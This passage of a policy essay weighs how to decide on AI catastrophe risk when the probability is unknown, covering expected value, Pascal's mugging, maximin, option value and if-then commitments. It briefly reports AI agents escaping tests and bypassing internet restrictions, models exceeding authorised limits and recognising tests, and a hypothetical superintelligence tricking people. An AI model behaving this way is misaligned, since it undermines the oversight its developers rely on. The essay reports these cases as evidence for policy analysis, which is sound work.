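Readers also can't tell from the figure how firm it is. A ticket in a ten-ticket raffle has a 10% chance of winning, and thinking harder about the raffle won't change that. A researcher's 10% estimate for AI catastrophe might become 3% or 30% after another year of evidence, and an equally well-informed colleague may already put it at 0.1%.

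A probability of catastrophe also depends on the event and the deadline. If Evan Hubinger's figure for extinction within a decade and the 10% from the 2026 expert survey are both described as "a 10% risk of AI catastrophe", a reader could easily think the survey confirmed his estimate. But the median expert may consider extinction within ten years very unlikely.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also pointed out that people who give a probability of catastrophe usually don't state what they assume will be done to prevent it. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, people would try to deflect it. A forecast that assumed this effort might be close to 0%, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission on the strength of that forecast. Astronomers can avoid the confusion by forecasting what happens if nobody acts. AI forecasters can't easily do that, since companies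 work on making their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions. Two people who both estimate 10% may therefore be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

People who decline to put a number on the risk of catastrophe still have to estimate it when they compare policies. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", and Hickman asks by how much. Narayanan and Kapoor object to giving such figures, so they can't consistently answer with one. But to say that restrictions would increase the risk, they must have some rough idea of how large it is with and without them.

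## How to decide when the probability is unknown

Governments and AI companies have to decide before forecasters agree, because carrying on as before is also a decision. They can multiply rough probabilities by rough estimates of harm, or they can use a rule that needs no probabilities.

### Expected value

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit, a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the measure removes a tenth of the risk. The expected benefit is:

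risk × 1/10 × 1,000 = 100 × risk

| Risk of catastrophe | Expected benefit | Result after paying 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | Loses 0.9 |
| 1% | 1 | Breaks even |
| 10% | 10 | Repays the cost tenfold |

To use this table, people only need to judge whether the risk is above or below 1%, not give an exact probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this kind of break-even analysis when people can give a range but nothing more precise. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should go ahead, even if it has no idea where in that range the benefits fall.

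For AI, the range of probability estimates often includes the break-even point. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%, at which the measure would cost more than it was worth. The median AI expert's estimate was 3%, at which it would be worth three times its cost. Both forecasters could still support a measure that did the same job at a cost of 0.2.

The calculation changes if the measure might backfire. Say a licensing scheme has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, perhaps because it drives research into secret laboratories. On average it cuts the risk by a fiftieth, which is worth 2 units if the risk is 10%. If the chances are reversed, the scheme does 2 units of expected damage on top of its cost, or 4 if the risk is 20%. So the higher people think the risk from AI is, the more reason they have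 to check whether a policy would reduce it.

When officials don't know how likely a catastrophe is, some leave it out of their calculations, which in effect treats the risk as zero. The legal scholar Daniel Farber warns that this could seriously skew the analysis, and gives runaway AI as one of his examples.

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

The result also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If counting everyone who might ever live raises the harm from 1,000 to a quadrillion, the measure breaks even at a risk of one in a hundred trillion. Almost any precaution against almost any imaginable danger would then be worth taking.

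Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back much more the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until paying looks like the better bet even if the chance that he is honest is tiny. If Pascal always maximises expected value, he hands over the wallet, and the next mugger can do the same.

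Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, but philosophers disagree about why. He could ignore probabilities below some threshold, or cap the value of any outcome. He could become more doubtful as the promised reward grows. Or he could notice that he has no more reason to believe this stranger's story than one in which a stranger punishes him for paying.

The usual argument for AI precautions doesn't rely on tiny probabilities or astronomical numbers of future people. Homeowners buy fire insurance against a yearly risk that is typically well below 1%. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive today, removing a tenth of that risk saves eight million lives in expectation. If the risk is one in ten million, as one of Chappell's critics suggests, removing a tenth of it saves 80, so a very expensive measure would be hard to justify.

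Pascal also has no evidence that the mugger can keep his promise. AI companies are openly trying to build superhuman systems, and some of their agents have already escaped from tests. People can dispute how much this shows, but they have evidence to assess as well as the size of the possible loss.

The comparison is fairer when someone's "1%" means only "I can't rule it out", or when they accept that the risk is tiny but argue that it matters because trillions of future lives are at stake. It doesn't apply just because one law or research grant has a tiny chance of making the difference. A single seat belt will probably never save anyone, but putting seat belts in every car is a good idea because crashes are common enough.

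### Rules for avoiding the worst case

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before anyone has established how likely a harm is. One of these rules, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With one option you either receive $100 or get shot, and with the other you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second option looks much more sensible.

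Maximin is too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth either 7 or 6 with one worth either 15 or 5. A person who follows maximin takes the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore adapts some conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and accepts maximin only when all of them hold:

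- Nobody can give reliable probabilities.
- The people deciding care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

AI meets the first and third conditions fairly easily. Sceptics who regard an AI takeover as science fiction deny that it meets the fourth. Another philosopher, David Resnik, suggests that a threat can count as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as an analogy or a precedent, even when its probability is unknown. Catastrophic misalignment probably meets that standard, since developers have already seen milder forms of misalignment.

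The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Someone with a disease that AI might help to cure cares a great deal about those gains. Requiring companies to report accidents would sacrifice very little of them, whereas a permanent ban on advanced AI might sacrifice most of them. Gardiner's conditions therefore give much clearer support to precautions that sacrifice few of these gains than to a ban.

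Sunstein worries that this makes the rule trivial, since anybody would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. He notes that earlier writers applied this reasoning to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, and that both examples now look badly out of date. They show that an unknown danger can turn out to be smaller than it seemed, and that avoiding it can have serious downsides.

Maximin can also recommend doing nothing. The measure from the first example might prevent a catastrophe, might prove unnecessary, or might fail:

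| | The measure prevents a catastrophe | There was never any danger | Catastrophe happens anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the measure | −1 | −1 | −1,001 |
| Do nothing | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

The worst result is −1,001 with the measure and −1,000 without it. Someone who follows maximin would therefore do nothing, to save one unit in the case where catastrophe happens either way.

Minimax regret avoids this result. A person using it asks how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice in the same circumstances. Taking the measure can be at most 1 unit worse than doing nothing, but doing nothing can be 999 units worse than taking the measure, so the person takes the measure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where the two rules differ in the same way, in which people might be able to save a dying lake by adding a chemical that harms the animals drinking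 from it.

But minimax regret also doesn't depend on how likely each column is. The person would take the measure even if it had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing anything, so a mugger who claims high enough stakes could exploit this rule too.

Sunstein's own rule leaves more room for judgement. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. One reason he gives is that the probability is sometimes unknown. His other two reasons are that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and that politicians delay precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. Those two would apply even if the probability were known.

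In the 2024 article, he says the decision should depend largely on how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and on what people would lose by avoiding it. Rough answers can be enough. If a new technology might bring in $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, banning it would avoid the worst case but make little sense. With AI, the possible gains and losses are both huge, so this test works better for judging a particular precaution than for deciding whether to have AI at all.

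Someone can also give extra weight to the worst case even when they know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) calls this "risk-avoidance" and distinguishes it from a dislike of unknown probabilities. Most people who buy insurance show it, because the premium is normally higher than their expected loss. Such a person might pay for the safety measure in the first example when the risk is 0.5%, even though it breaks even only at 1%.

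### Can precaution forbid everything?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein argued that the strongest forms of precaution are "literally paralyzing", because regulating something can create risks just as leaving it alone can. A rule against creating any risk to health would forbid governments from holding AI back, because people may die of diseases it would have helped to cure, and also from leaving it alone, because AI itself may kill people.

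Defenders of precaution reply that this objection works only if every risk, however small, triggers the rule and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. The medical example doesn't paralyse a rule that covers only catastrophes, because those deaths, though terrible, wouldn't count as one. But such a rule would still weigh against both restricting AI and leaving it unrestricted if restrictions could themselves make a catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

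### Policies that help in several futures

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say governments can't solve the problem by compromising between the two sides, because some policies that reduce one danger increase the other. If only a few companies have powerful AI, governments can more easily watch them for signs of an uncontrollable system, but those companies also gain a lot of power over everyone else. Releasing models for anyone to use spreads that power but would make a superintelligence harder to contain.

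They would start with "no regret" policies, which help whichever side is right. Their examples include protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report harmful incidents, hiring more technical experts into government and building early warning systems. Gathering evidence is a large part of this, because researchers know very little about how criminals use AI, and the main public database of AI incidents relies on news reports, which cover only what journalists find interesting.

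Every policy takes money and officials' time, so none is entirely free of regret. But a policy with other benefits needs a much smaller risk of catastrophe to justify it. If the safety measure that costs 1 also brings 0.9 of ordinary benefits, such as fewer computer break-ins, the risk of catastrophe has to justify only the remaining 0.1. The measure then breaks even at a risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, and both the superforecasters and the AI experts could support it.

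Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on moral grounds that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to banning AI research based on someone's p(doom). The usual answer is that governments may restrict freedom in order to protect others from harm, and some philosophers extend this to harms that are severe and scientifically plausible but have no known probability. People who think AI might kill them also haven't agreed to take that risk.

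For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage. Work on it has to begin beforehand. Preparing for an AI-assisted pandemic might mean screening orders for dangerous genetic material and improving the response to outbreaks. These measures would help even if AI had nothing to do with the disease.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Governments could control exports of advanced chips, license developers, or ban the publication of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They think such limits would be very hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. Governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance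 to keep enforcing the limits.

They also think that nonproliferation could leave society more fragile. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers would be able to study the most advanced systems closely. A country that relied on keeping a model secret would have weak defences if somebody stole it.

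These are good reasons not to rely on nonproliferation alone, but weaker reasons to reject it altogether. Even imperfect controls can delay the spread of the strongest models, and a delay of a year or two would be valuable if people used it to repair their defences.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals are also riskier than the "no regret" ones. They want governments to promote competition, including through openly released models, and they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so a government that changed its mind could only stop future releases.

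### If the system can defeat the defences

AI Futures Project's objection that ordinary security works only against ordinary opponents applies to resilience too. Ordinary security assumes that a company can trust some of its tools, such as its spam filter, that attackers have limited resources, and that the courts and police will still be there after an attack. Alexander and his colleagues think a hostile superintelligence could make all three assumptions false. Resilience also requires that enough people survive the shock and remain in control.

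This is a strong objection to relying on resilience against a superintelligence, but a much weaker one to building resilience now, since no existing system is that capable. Better defences might also stop a dangerous system while it is still fairly weak.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* about the checkpoints at which Richards and colleagues expect people to stop and reconsider. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints after the arrival of a superintelligence would help much, because such a system could persuade or trick people into giving it what it needed. If they are right, the most important decision is whether to build a superintelligence, and people have to decide before they can observe one.

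### Waiting for a warning

The International AI Safety Report calls this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, with little evidence, may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late to protect people.

The first example can show what waiting is worth. Imagine that in a year everybody will know for certain whether the danger is real. If the chance that it's real is 10%, taking the measure now has an expected benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, for a net gain of 9. If the government waits, it pays only if the danger is real, so its expected cost falls to 0.1. But the measure might no longer work by then:

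net gain from waiting = 10 × (1 − chance of being too late) − 0.1

Waiting is better only if the chance of being too late is below 9%. If the danger has a 1% chance of being real, waiting is better unless acting later would almost certainly be too late. People who think the risk is small therefore have a good reason to prefer monitoring to immediate restrictions, provided somebody does the monitoring. The calculation favors waiting too much, though, because it assumes the truth will become obvious within a year, and a system that hides its aims might never give a clear warning.

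A government can take a middle course between full restrictions and waiting. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposes that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should buy an "option", meaning that they pay now to keep the ability to prevent it later. For AI, a government could pass a law that lets it halt a training run, and could train inspectors to judge when to do so. If the danger proved imaginary, the country would have lost only the cost of the preparations.

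If-then commitments specify in advance what will count as a warning and what will follow. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, set out the idea for the Carnegie Endowment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that customers couldn't easily get that help. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who thinks it will never exist can both agree to this commitment, because the second person expects never to have to act on it.

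The promise works only if the test that triggers it is reliable. Models that recognise tests may appear safer than they are, and a company may interpret its own threshold loosely when a rival is close to a release. A company can also rewrite the rule. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

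OpenAI did act on one of its thresholds, restricting what customers could do with a model but still releasing it. On 1 September 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later, but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

### Does worrying about catastrophe distract from present harms?

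Every precaution uses money and attention that could go elsewhere. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, including biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Some add that such talk helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful and letting executives steer the debate towards distant dangers.

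Swoboda and colleagues examined these claims in January 2025 and found them largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, as talk of extinction spread, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Politicians also kept dealing with present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The paper isn't neutral, because one co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

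Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

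This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide between AI's dangers. But reading a headline takes little time, while parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. The experiments don't show whether a minister who spends a month on extinction risk neglects algorithmic bias. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs of this kind. These trade-offs are smallest for policies that address both problems, such as incident reporting and access for outside researchers.

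### What companies and governments did in late 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, AI companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning the company uses to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests run by outside firms and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

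OpenAI stopped training again in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The company said it would resume training its latest models only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

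These pauses show that a leading company can stop when it sees a problem, which some people had doubted. But the companies paused after the agents had misbehaved, and each decided for itself when to stop and what was safe enough to continue. Amodei's September proposal to pace AI development would give outsiders a larger role, starting with independent evaluators working inside the laboratories. Anthropic committed to that step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though his company had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

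Governments mostly chose voluntary measures. On 25 September the United States announced that it had agreed with China to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Four days later President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures are close to the "no regret" policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

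Binding rules are taking effect more slowly. The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027.
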